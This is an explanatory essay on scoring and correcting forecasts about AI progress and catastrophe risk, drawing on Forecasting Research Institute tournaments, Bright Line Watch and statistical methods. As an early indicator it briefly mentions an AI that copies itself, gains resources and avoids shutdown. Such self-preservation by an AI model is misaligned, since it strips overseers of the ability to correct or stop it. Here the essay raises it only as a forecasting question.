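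The likelihood ratio is an e-value for the claim that Tom's 50% is exactly right, because if it is, the average result of a bet is 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1. But Tom can have the better Brier score without being exactly right, as long as the true rate is below 60%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. To rule that out, the grader has to bet against 60% instead. Each event then multiplies the money by 0.7/0.6, and each non-event by 0.3/0.4. If the true rate is 70%, expected evidence of 20 to 1 takes 139 questions instead of 36. Henzi and Ziegel acknowledge that the freedom to stop at any time also makes their method less likely to detect real differences than a test with a fixed number of questions.

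One test's null hypothesis is that one forecaster is at least as good as the other on *every* question. Rejecting it shows only that the other was sometimes better, and a single year of fast AI progress could be enough to show that for a permanent optimist. Choe and Ramdas instead estimate the *average* difference in scores so far, with a confidence band that stays valid however often anyone checks it. Their method doesn't assume that the thing being forecast behaves the same way over time.

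"Comparing Sequential Forecasters" compares FiveThirtyEight with the betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The odds were better on average, but the confidence band on the difference in scores made this clear only after about 10,000 games. The difference was small because both sources were good and their forecasts were similar. Nobody will have 10,000 resolved AI questions on two commentators, so graders should expect to tell them apart only when their forecasts differ a lot.

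A reader with only one forecaster to judge can use a related method from *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021). It uses e-values to test whether the forecaster is calibrated, and the reader can again stop the test at any time.

These methods measure past performance and don't establish who will be better when the pace of AI changes. Their simplest versions also assume that each result is known before the next forecast, so 30 AI questions open at once and all resolving in December are closer to one bet than to 30.

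### Choosing questions that a lean can't win

A useful set of questions includes some on which a permanent optimist should do badly and some on which a permanent pessimist should. Suppose a well-informed forecaster correctly gives a 70% chance to each milestone of one kind, such as software benchmarks, and 30% to each of another, such as household robots. A permanent optimist gives 80% to everything. It takes about 106 independent benchmark questions to expect evidence of 20 to 1 against the optimist, but only about five robot questions. For a permanent pessimist who always says 20%, the numbers are reversed. Ten questions, five of each kind, could therefore be enough to reach 20 to 1 against both, while 100 benchmark questions would be expected to fall short against the optimist.

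The grader has to choose the two kinds before the results are known, as with any division of a record. One practical way is to ask both sides which milestones they expect to come late and which early, and to include plenty of each.

Questions about order, such as "Will an AI pass test A before test B?", are especially useful. Expecting AI to pass both tests early, or both late, gives a forecaster no advantage, so the forecaster has to know something about the two tests. A change in the overall pace of AI also tends to move both dates together, so the answers to these questions should be less correlated with each other than the answers to questions about dates.

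Asking about subjects with different causes makes it harder for a permanent optimist or pessimist to score well by luck. In the 2022 tournament, people who expected rapid change did badly on the green technology questions but well on the AI questions. Within AI, a grader could ask about benchmarks, electricity supply, regulation, robot dexterity and employment. Questions should also resolve over several years, so that the record can include both fast and slow periods.

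The grader needs a separate set of questions to detect a lean toward optimism or pessimism about outcomes. It might include questions about harms that have been growing, such as AI-assisted fraud, and about feared harms that seem unlikely within the period, such as a sharp rise in national unemployment. A permanent optimist should do badly on the first kind and a permanent pessimist on the second.

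## Forecasts of catastrophe that cannot be scored in time

A forecast of human extinction can be scored only if people survive, and then whoever gave extinction the lowest probability gets the best score. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment with sceptics and worried participants asked about a wider class of events, "existential catastrophe", which includes a collapse that leaves some people alive. But *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, counts a collapse only if the population stays below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years, so the survivors couldn't resolve that question either.

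### What quiet years show

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI carries a 1% or a 10% risk of extinction each year. The chance of five quiet years is 0.99⁵, or 95%, if the risk is 1%, and 0.9⁵, or 59%, if it is 10%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lower figure is right becomes

(0.5 × 0.951) / (0.5 × 0.951 + 0.5 × 0.590) = 0.62

Five years without a catastrophe therefore raise this person's confidence in the lower figure from 50% to 62% and reduce their estimate of the coming year's risk from 5.5% to 4.4%. It would take 32 years without a catastrophe to produce 20-to-1 evidence for the lower figure, and about 330 to produce equally strong evidence for an annual risk of 0.1% over one of 1%.

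Real forecasts are even harder to separate. In the 2023 experiment, the final median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the worried group. If none happens, the median sceptic will have given that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the median worried participant 80%, which favours the sceptic by only 1.25 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the worried participant by about 170 to 1, but nobody could use the result.

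Anyone who thinks the danger begins with superhuman AI, as Yudkowsky does, expects no catastrophe before then. Sceptics don't expect one either, so quiet years before superhuman AI can't support one view over the other.

### Accuracy on nearer questions

Nobody can score forecasts of catastrophe in time, and accuracy on shorter-term questions gave little reason to prefer high or low estimates of risk in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament's median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and its median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of each of several long-term risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

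Accuracy and risk estimates could still be related. With 169 participants, chance can produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. A score based on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, which makes the observed correlation smaller than the true one. The reduction would be about a fifth if the questions were as informative as the Good Judgment Project's, and about two-fifths if they overlapped so much that they were only as informative as ten such questions. A strong link would probably have shown up, but a true correlation of 0.25 could have gone unnoticed. Many of the questions also had nothing to do with AI, and skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen may be a poor guide to skill at forecasting AI risk.

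More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. But near-term questions can't distinguish between forecasters who give similar answers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts only on long-range questions. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for confirming evidence more freely when embarrassing feedback is far off. The same pattern would appear if those participants honestly believed that the danger comes late.

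Another result is better evidence of a general lean towards good or bad outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Sound reasoning could explain part of this, since AI might make the other two more likely. But the same pattern would appear if some participants leaned towards bad outcomes whatever the subject, and others towards good ones.

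### Eight weeks of argument

The 2023 experiment was designed to find out why the two sides disagreed. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view and suggest questions that might change their minds.

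The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, so some of the small convergence was a response to the news rather than to the other side's arguments.

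Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the gap that remained.

Misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement between the two groups. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and each group's list for the other side mostly matched that side's own list. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noted one exception, which is that the worried group listed the argument that survival requires many things to go right, but the sceptics omitted it from their list of the worried group's arguments. The omission may not mean much, because the full report quotes only one worried participant making the argument.

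Different expectations for the years to 2030 also explain little, since no single near-term question accounted for more than about 5–10% of the disagreement.

Different expectations for the long run explain much more of the disagreement. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes short of extinction, such as the loss of half the population or widespread misery, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance of a very bad result from AI and the median worried participant gave 40%. The worried group placed most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period, so someone who is sceptical about catastrophe this century isn't necessarily an optimist about AI.

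The last explanation was a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Another reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past will rely more on theory, because they have to explain why the break will happen. That is plausible, but so is a third reader's reply that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

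### Closed minds or different priors

*Priors* are what people believe before they see the evidence they share. Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same priors, who all know each other's conclusions and know that everyone is rational, can't keep disagreeing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. Two reasonable people with different priors can argue for eight weeks, learn the same facts and still disagree widely.

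Experts also often change their views only slightly when they argue with each other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars who had completed joint projects with their scientific opponents. About a third reported that someone had changed their beliefs, a quarter reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated. Most of those projects could at least run an experiment on the point in dispute, but nobody can run one to test a forecast of extinction.

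In odds, the median sceptic's forecast rose by a factor of 1.2 and the median worried participant's fell by a factor of 1.3, so the size of the revisions doesn't suggest that one side was more stubborn. The sceptics couldn't have expected to move far, because by the martingale property a rational person at 0.1% can't assign more than a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%.

Different priors seem the better explanation, mainly because both groups named events that would change their forecasts a lot. However, one finding is evidence against it. For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, these people were superforecasters. For the worried group, they were five well-known researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Rosenberg and colleagues think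 this is most likely because participants would take a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable for one person, but if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, the group can ignore evidence for years.

### Conditional forecasts on early indicators

A conditional forecast links a question that will resolve soon to one that can't. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and says that she would then raise her forecast to 28%. Her two possible future forecasts must average 20%, so if the AI doesn't do this, she should go to

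(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 15.7%

The researchers compared indicators by calculating how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would remove on average. They measured uncertainty as −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0.500 for Alice now and would average 0.490 once she knew the answer. Her indicator therefore removes about 2% of her uncertainty, close to the result for the worried group's best questions.

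Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for indicators. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that took ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. The table gives median forecasts for some of them. (Because each figure is a separate median, the figures in a row don't always average out as Alice's do.)

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe risk if yes / if no | Worried: chance of event | Worried: catastrophe risk if yes / if no |
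|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 23% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 17% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20% | 6% / 32% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 19% |
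| AI solves new mathematics problems | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% | 10% | 20% / 24% |

The last row is relevant to the mathematical proofs of 2026. Judging by these answers, the proofs give neither side much reason to change its estimate of catastrophe. Anyone who cites them as support for a forecast of catastrophe would need to explain why the worried group expected such proofs to make it slightly less worried.

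When an indicator resolves, a grader can score the probability people gave it and check whether they then revise their catastrophe forecasts as they said they would. A permanent pessimist or optimist about outcomes would probably fail to make those revisions.

Nobody can check whether the promised revision was the right size. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities and the sceptics raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% as promised, they have been consistent, but the right answer might have been 0.2% or 30%.

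The answers also seem fragile. The worried group's median forecast of catastrophe if AI killed people in two disasters of increasing size was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the hour-long one. Without the disasters it was about 23% in both, so either more thought or a change in wording made the disasters lower the forecast instead of raising it. People may also imagine different events when they read the same question. Asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person may picture one that defies governments, while a sceptic may picture a harmless technicality.

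Conditional forecasts don't measure cause and effect. A government might pass strict AI laws because AI has become frightening, so a forecaster could expect more danger in a world with such laws and still think the laws help.

### Reciprocal scoring

Another substitute rewards people for predicting other forecasters instead of the event. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe how it works:

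1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group, and earns more the closer they come.
3. If people expect the other group to look hard for the truth, their own best estimate of the truth is also their best guess at what that group will say.

The third step can fail. Suppose three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize if they all agree. They could each do serious research and say 500 million, but they would also win if each did a quick search and said 100 million, or did nothing and said zero. Karger and colleagues show that the lazy answers no longer win if everyone knows that at least one person will always do the research, provided they also expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer.

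An experiment tested reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for matching a panel of superforecasters, on 1,284 people recruited online. They forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid cases, about four weeks ahead. Some could win a prize for accuracy, some for matching the panel, and some only by lottery. The median error scores, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The accuracy prize worked slightly better than the matching prize when the scoring covered the full range of each forecast and not just its midpoint. Reciprocal scoring can therefore get people to try nearly as hard as a normal score does, at least on questions where effort improves forecasts for the next month.

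In a second study, two separate teams of skilled forecasters estimated how many American lives various Covid policies would save. Their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. But in August 2020, the forecasters' median estimate of US Covid deaths for that year was 280,000, and the true figure was just under 379,000. Forecasters can predict each other well and still all be wrong, so reciprocal scoring can't detect a bias that the whole group shares. For example, superforecasters who all gave AI a 2% chance of a mathematics gold medal would have earned excellent reciprocal scores.

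It can also penalise people for knowing something the others don't. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey after the Covid study, seven admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the average difference was only about 15%.

In the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe from every source. This is weak evidence that the risks are low, because someone who assumes that everyone thinks as they do will predict the group well if their own view is typical, even if it is wrong.

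### Whether these probabilities should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should give such probabilities no weight. A forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. A good theory can also justify one, as physics does for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The only remaining basis is the forecaster's judgment, backed by a track record, and Narayanan and Kapoor think no track record can show skill at judging very rare events.

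They support this with a thought experiment. One forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with the log score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

Those numbers overstate the difficulty. If both people answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough under the log score, or about 1,000 if the grader uses only events with a true probability below 1%. Larger errors show up much sooner. Someone who gives a 20% chance to each of a series of unrelated events, when the true chance of each is 0.12%, will usually be behind by 20 to 1 after 14 questions. A grader can therefore detect a general habit of exaggerating rare dangers. The stronger part of the argument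 is that a person could judge other rare events well and still be badly wrong about AI.

Estimates of extinction risk also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In one survey of the public, they were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament results. An institute employee replied that the wording probably mattered less to experts and superforecasters, but nobody had tested this.

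Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high, because people who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to study or forecast it. They would prefer forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, and policies that help even if the risk of extinction is negligible.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), by a Metaculus employee, replies that "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which raises the question of how much. The reply uses Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example of useful numbers for an unusual event. In the winter of 2021–22, newspapers disagreed about whether Russia would invade, while the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% two weeks before the invasion. But that question resolved within three months, so the example doesn't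 show that anyone can give a useful probability of extinction by 2100.

The best reply is that a decision implies a probability even if nobody states one. If a policy costs c and would remove a share r of the risk of a catastrophe that costs L, it is worth adopting when the probability of the catastrophe is above

c / (r × L)

Suppose a safety rule costs 1 unit and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that costs 500. The rule is worth adopting if the risk is above 1/250, or 0.4%. A government that weighs costs and benefits in this way and rejects the rule is acting as if the risk were below 0.4%, whether or not it believes in forecasts. A researcher who models AI risk makes a similar point in a comment on a post by Marcus, arguing that such probabilities matter only in relation to particular decisions.

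This argument shows that governments can't avoid judging the risk, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate reliable. It also depends on L and r. If L includes everyone who might ever live, the threshold falls almost to zero and nearly any precaution looks worthwhile, a line of reasoning Narayanan and Kapoor compare to Pascal's wager. If they are right that restrictions would increase the risk, r is negative, and no probability of catastrophe would justify the restrictions.

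Whether the disagreement matters depends on the threshold. At 0.4%, the median sceptic would reject the safety rule and the median worried participant would support it. If the rule cost a tenth as much, the threshold would be 0.04% and both would support it. One sceptic in the 2023 experiment thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

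## Correcting for a known lean

A forecaster who errs in a known direction can still be useful. If a commentator's probabilities for AI milestones have usually been too low, a reader can raise the next one instead of ignoring it. This helps only if the commentator has tended to give higher probabilities to milestones that were reached than to those that weren't.

### A lean and a lack of information

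Signal detection theory measures a lean and a lack of information separately. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain it with a glaucoma test that measures eye pressure. In their illustration, healthy eyes have a pressure between 0 and 40 and diseased eyes between 10 and 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. The doctor has to pick a cutoff, say 30, and treat every reading at or above it as disease. Lowering the cutoff catches more disease but causes more false alarms. The position of the cutoff is the *criterion*. *Sensitivity* is how well the test separates the two groups, and moving the cutoff doesn't change it.

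Swets and colleagues also give figures for breast cancer screening. A radiologist who orders more tests whenever the chance of cancer is above 5% might catch 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 20% of healthy women. With a cutoff of 2%, the same radiologist would catch 95% and wrongly flag 50%. The standard formulas use z, which converts a proportion into a distance along the bell curve (0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80%, 1.64 for 95%):

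sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Sensitivity is nearly the same at the stricter cutoff (1.68) and the looser one (1.64), but the criterion falls from 0 to −0.82. A negative criterion means a tendency to say yes.

Someone who calls nine in ten new AI systems dangerous, regardless of what they are like, has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 90%. Their sensitivity is zero, and changing their criterion won't improve it. In probability forecasts, discrimination corresponds to sensitivity and the lean to the criterion. The BIN model separates information from bias in a similar way.

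### Shifting the odds

Suppose someone who leans slow on speed has said 20% to many AI milestones, and half of them arrived on time. The odds are 0.25 for a probability of 20% and 1 for 50%, so the reader should multiply this person's odds by 4. That is the same as adding ln 4, or 1.39, to the *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the person later says 40%, the corrected log-odds are

ln(0.4/0.6) + ln 4 = −0.41 + 1.39 = 0.98

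which is a probability of about 73%.

Multiplying the odds by 4 turns a forecast of 80% into 94%. Adding 30 percentage points to every forecast would be simpler, but it would turn 80% into 110%. Multiplying the odds also suits one plausible cause of a lean. Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster who reads the evidence correctly but starts with odds four times too low on every question will also end with odds four times too low, and multiplying by 4 corrects this exactly.

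After the same shift, a constant forecaster's predictions are still much less useful. Suppose two forecasters both lean slow and predict the same 20 milestones, ten of which arrive on time. The first gives a 50% chance to ten milestones, eight of which arrive on time, and a 6% chance to the other ten, two of which do. Multiplying the odds by 4 raises these forecasts to 80% and 20%, and the Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.16. The second gives every milestone a 20% chance. The shift raises every forecast to 50% and improves the score from 0.34 to 0.25, but the corrected forecasts contain no information beyond the base rate.

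The size of the shift is an estimate. If the 50% comes from five events out of ten, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 24% to 76%, and a 40% forecast, once corrected, could be anywhere from 45% to 90%. With 50 events out of 100, the range for the corrected forecast narrows to 64–80%.

### Bright Line Watch's correction for pessimism

The best worked example comes from Bright Line Watch, which surveys political scientists about American democracy. It checked their past forecasts of 69 events that would be bad for democracy, with an average of 254 forecasts per event. The average forecast was 45%, and 22% of the events happened. The experts leaned towards bad outcomes but could still tell likely events from unlikely ones. Only one of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50% happened, compared with 13 of the 16 above 75%.

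Bright Line Watch corrected the medians by fitting a smooth curve that relates each median forecast to the chance that the event happens. The curve is a generalised additive model with a logit link, which lets the size of the correction vary and keeps every result between 0% and 100%. The table gives four points on the curve and the change in odds that each implies.

| Experts' median | Corrected forecast | Odds divided by |
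|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 6.1 |
| 65% | 30% | 4.3 |
| 70% | 41% | 3.4 |
| 80% | 65% | 2.2 |

A single shift in log-odds would have fitted these experts badly, because it would have divided all their odds by the same number. The large correction at 50% may partly correct for ignorance. Bright Line Watch's *Accelerated transgressions in the second Trump presidency* notes that answers near 50% often indicate a lack of information, and the curve replaces them with probabilities closer to the base rate.

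The correction lowered the Brier score of individual forecasts from 0.20 to 0.14. Taking the median of the experts' forecasts alone lowered it to 0.17, and doing both lowered it to 0.10. These gains are probably overstated, because Bright Line Watch seems to have scored the corrected forecasts on the same events it used to draw the curve. It also had too few neutral or positive events to compare with the negative ones, so the experts may overestimate the chance of anything unusual, good or bad.

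Later events are a fairer test. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* gives corrected forecasts, made in September 2025, for seven events that could happen by the end of 2026. Two of them had happened by August 2026, according to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). The government had tried to revoke a naturalised American's citizenship over conduct after naturalisation, and senior Justice Department officials had overridden normal procedures to pursue an opponent or critic of the president. The correction had lowered the Justice Department forecast from about 70% to 41%, while Metaculus forecasters gave 67%.

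If none of the other five happens by the end of the year, the Brier score for all seven will be about 0.22 with the correction and 0.36 without it. (Three of the uncorrected forecasts are estimates read off the curve.) The correction would then have helped overall, but 0.22 is far worse than the 0.10 on the original events. Seven related events are too little evidence to conclude much more.

### Stretching company leaders' dates

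Todd's rule of thumb is a similar correction. When AI company leaders predict that something will take six months, the rule changes the estimate to between six and 18 months. It multiplies the predicted wait by a number between one and three, just as the shift in log-odds multiplies the odds.

According to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026), Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Stretching the six months to as many as eighteen gives a date between September 2025 and September 2026. The claim is also vague about whose code counts, and the rule doesn't help with that. The share of code written by AI could be very different at an AI company and at a bank.

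The evidence behind the rule is much thinner than Bright Line Watch's. It rests on one writer's reading of about 18 months of remarks, with no count of how often the stretched dates were right. The rule also assumes that the promised thing will happen eventually. In 2016, Musk promised a self-driving trip across the US by the end of 2017. The rule would have moved that date to about mid-2020, and the trip still hadn't happened by then.

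### When the source or the conditions change

A correction measured in one period can make later forecasts worse. Suppose again that 77% of AI milestones arrive on time in fast years and 23% in slow years, and that a forecaster with no lean says 50% because nobody can tell which kind of year is coming. A grader who has seen only a fast year will wrongly conclude that this person leans slow, and will multiply their odds by 3.3. If the next year is slow, the correction turns 50% into 77% and worsens the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.47.

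Forecasters also learn, as Todd did in 2025. He forecast that METR's time horizon at 80% success would reach six hours by the end of 2026, about twice what most of the expert panel expected, and he thinks the forecast is on track. A reader who raised that number to correct for his earlier errors would probably have overshot. Forecasters can also start exaggerating because they know readers discount what they say, and then the old discount is too small.

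A correction also depends on the type of question used to measure it. In early 2025 the corrected expert forecasts gave Kash Patel a lower chance of becoming FBI director than Metaculus forecasters did, and the Senate confirmed him. Bright Line Watch had measured the experts' pessimism on threats to democracy, many of them unusual, whereas the Senate confirms most of a president's nominees. In July 2026 Bright Line Watch also asked experts how likely attempts to undermine democracy were to succeed if someone made them. It suspected these answers were too pessimistic as well, but had no earlier answers of that kind to calculate a correction from.

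A correction for a group can also be wrong for some of its members. Experts who had completed at least ten of Bright Line Watch's surveys were less pessimistic and more accurate than those who had completed one or two, so a correction based on all the experts is probably too strong for the frequent participants.

Warning people about a bias is not enough to correct it. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) point out in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that reducing a bias requires knowing its direction and size. Intelligence agencies warn their analysts about overconfidence, but studies have found that strategic intelligence forecasts were underconfident. Moving such forecasts closer to 0% or 100% improved their calibration, so more warnings against overconfidence could do harm. Similarly, a reader who has heard that AI is overhyped may discount every forecast of fast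 progress, even those that already underestimate its speed.

### Warnings and probabilities

Someone who often warns of disasters that don't happen may have no lean towards bad outcomes. Whether to give a warning depends on costs as well as on the probability. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses the same kind of threshold as the one for adopting a safety rule. If a response removes the danger completely, it is worth responding when

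probability of danger > cost of responding / cost of the danger without a response

In Nesse's example, an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away burns 100 calories, and a lion attack would do as much harm as losing 10,000, so the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. If the chance is just above 1% each time, about 99% of the alarms will be false, but running will still be the right choice every time.

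Similarly, suppose an AI company can pause a system for $1 million whenever a monitor reports odd behaviour, and a pause would prevent a failure that costs $200 million. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 0.5%. If the chance is 2% each time, 49 of every 50 pauses will be unnecessary on average, but the 50 pauses will cost $50 million and prevent one $200 million failure. A safety team that said 2% each time would be perfectly calibrated, but a grader who counted the 49 unnecessary pauses as failed predictions would wrongly conclude that the team leaned towards pessimism.

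The same reasoning can justify enthusiasm. An investor can sensibly back an AI company with a 5% chance of success if success would pay 50 times the stake.

This doesn't justify an alarm that never stops, because such an alarm sounds the same whether or not there is danger. The formula also leaves out the harm false alarms cause by leading people to stop responding.

A speaker can blur a warning with a forecast by saying that something *will* happen when they mean that it is worth preventing. If nothing happens, they can use the "right mistake" defence, and if disaster happens, they can claim to have predicted it. Asking them for a probability and for the harms that justify the warning prevents this. A grader can score the probability, and a reader who disagrees about the harms can work out a different threshold for warning.

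### Incentives to repeat one message

A commentator's audience may come for one message. Groups that study AI risk may find it easier to raise money when the danger looks large, and AI companies benefit when investors expect rapid progress. There is little direct evidence of how much these incentives distort forecasts about AI. Tetlock's observation that the media favor tenacity suggests that audiences reward a constant message, but he was studying politics.

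*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compares researchers' forecasts for their own trials with what happened. On average, they gave their trials a 59.6% chance of achieving the main result, and 43.3% did. They gave a 72.2% chance of finishing on time, and 13.4% did. Their optimism is what you would expect from people with a stake in the result, though people also tend to be overconfident about their own plans when they have nothing to gain from it.

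The researchers' forecasts still helped distinguish trials that achieved their main result from trials that didn't. In a pair with one of each, the successful trial had the higher forecast about 77% of the time. But the forecasts' Brier score for the main result was 0.25, no better than always forecasting 50%, so a reader who looked only at the score would have dismissed forecasts that a correction could have made useful.

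Judging AI forecasters by their motives would have misled readers about who was most wrong. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters made larger errors about speed than company leaders, who had much more reason to exaggerate. Many people accused his March 2025 article of falling for chief executives' hype, but its errors were underestimates.

A forecaster's motive indicates at most the direction of an error, and correcting the error also requires knowing its size. Even the direction is often unclear. The head of an AI company could exaggerate AI's dangers to make the technology look powerful, or play them down to avoid regulation. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* had once assumed that people forecast AGI too early because they wanted to live to see it, but later concluded that the bias ran the other way. They had repeatedly found that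 adjusting for people's motives was easy to justify and "actively misleading".

A forecaster's track record reflects the effect of their motives, along with every other cause of error. Motives matter more when the forecaster has no record or when their motives change. If a researcher with a good record takes a job at an AI company, or starts selling a newsletter to worried readers, a correction based on their earlier forecasts may no longer fit.
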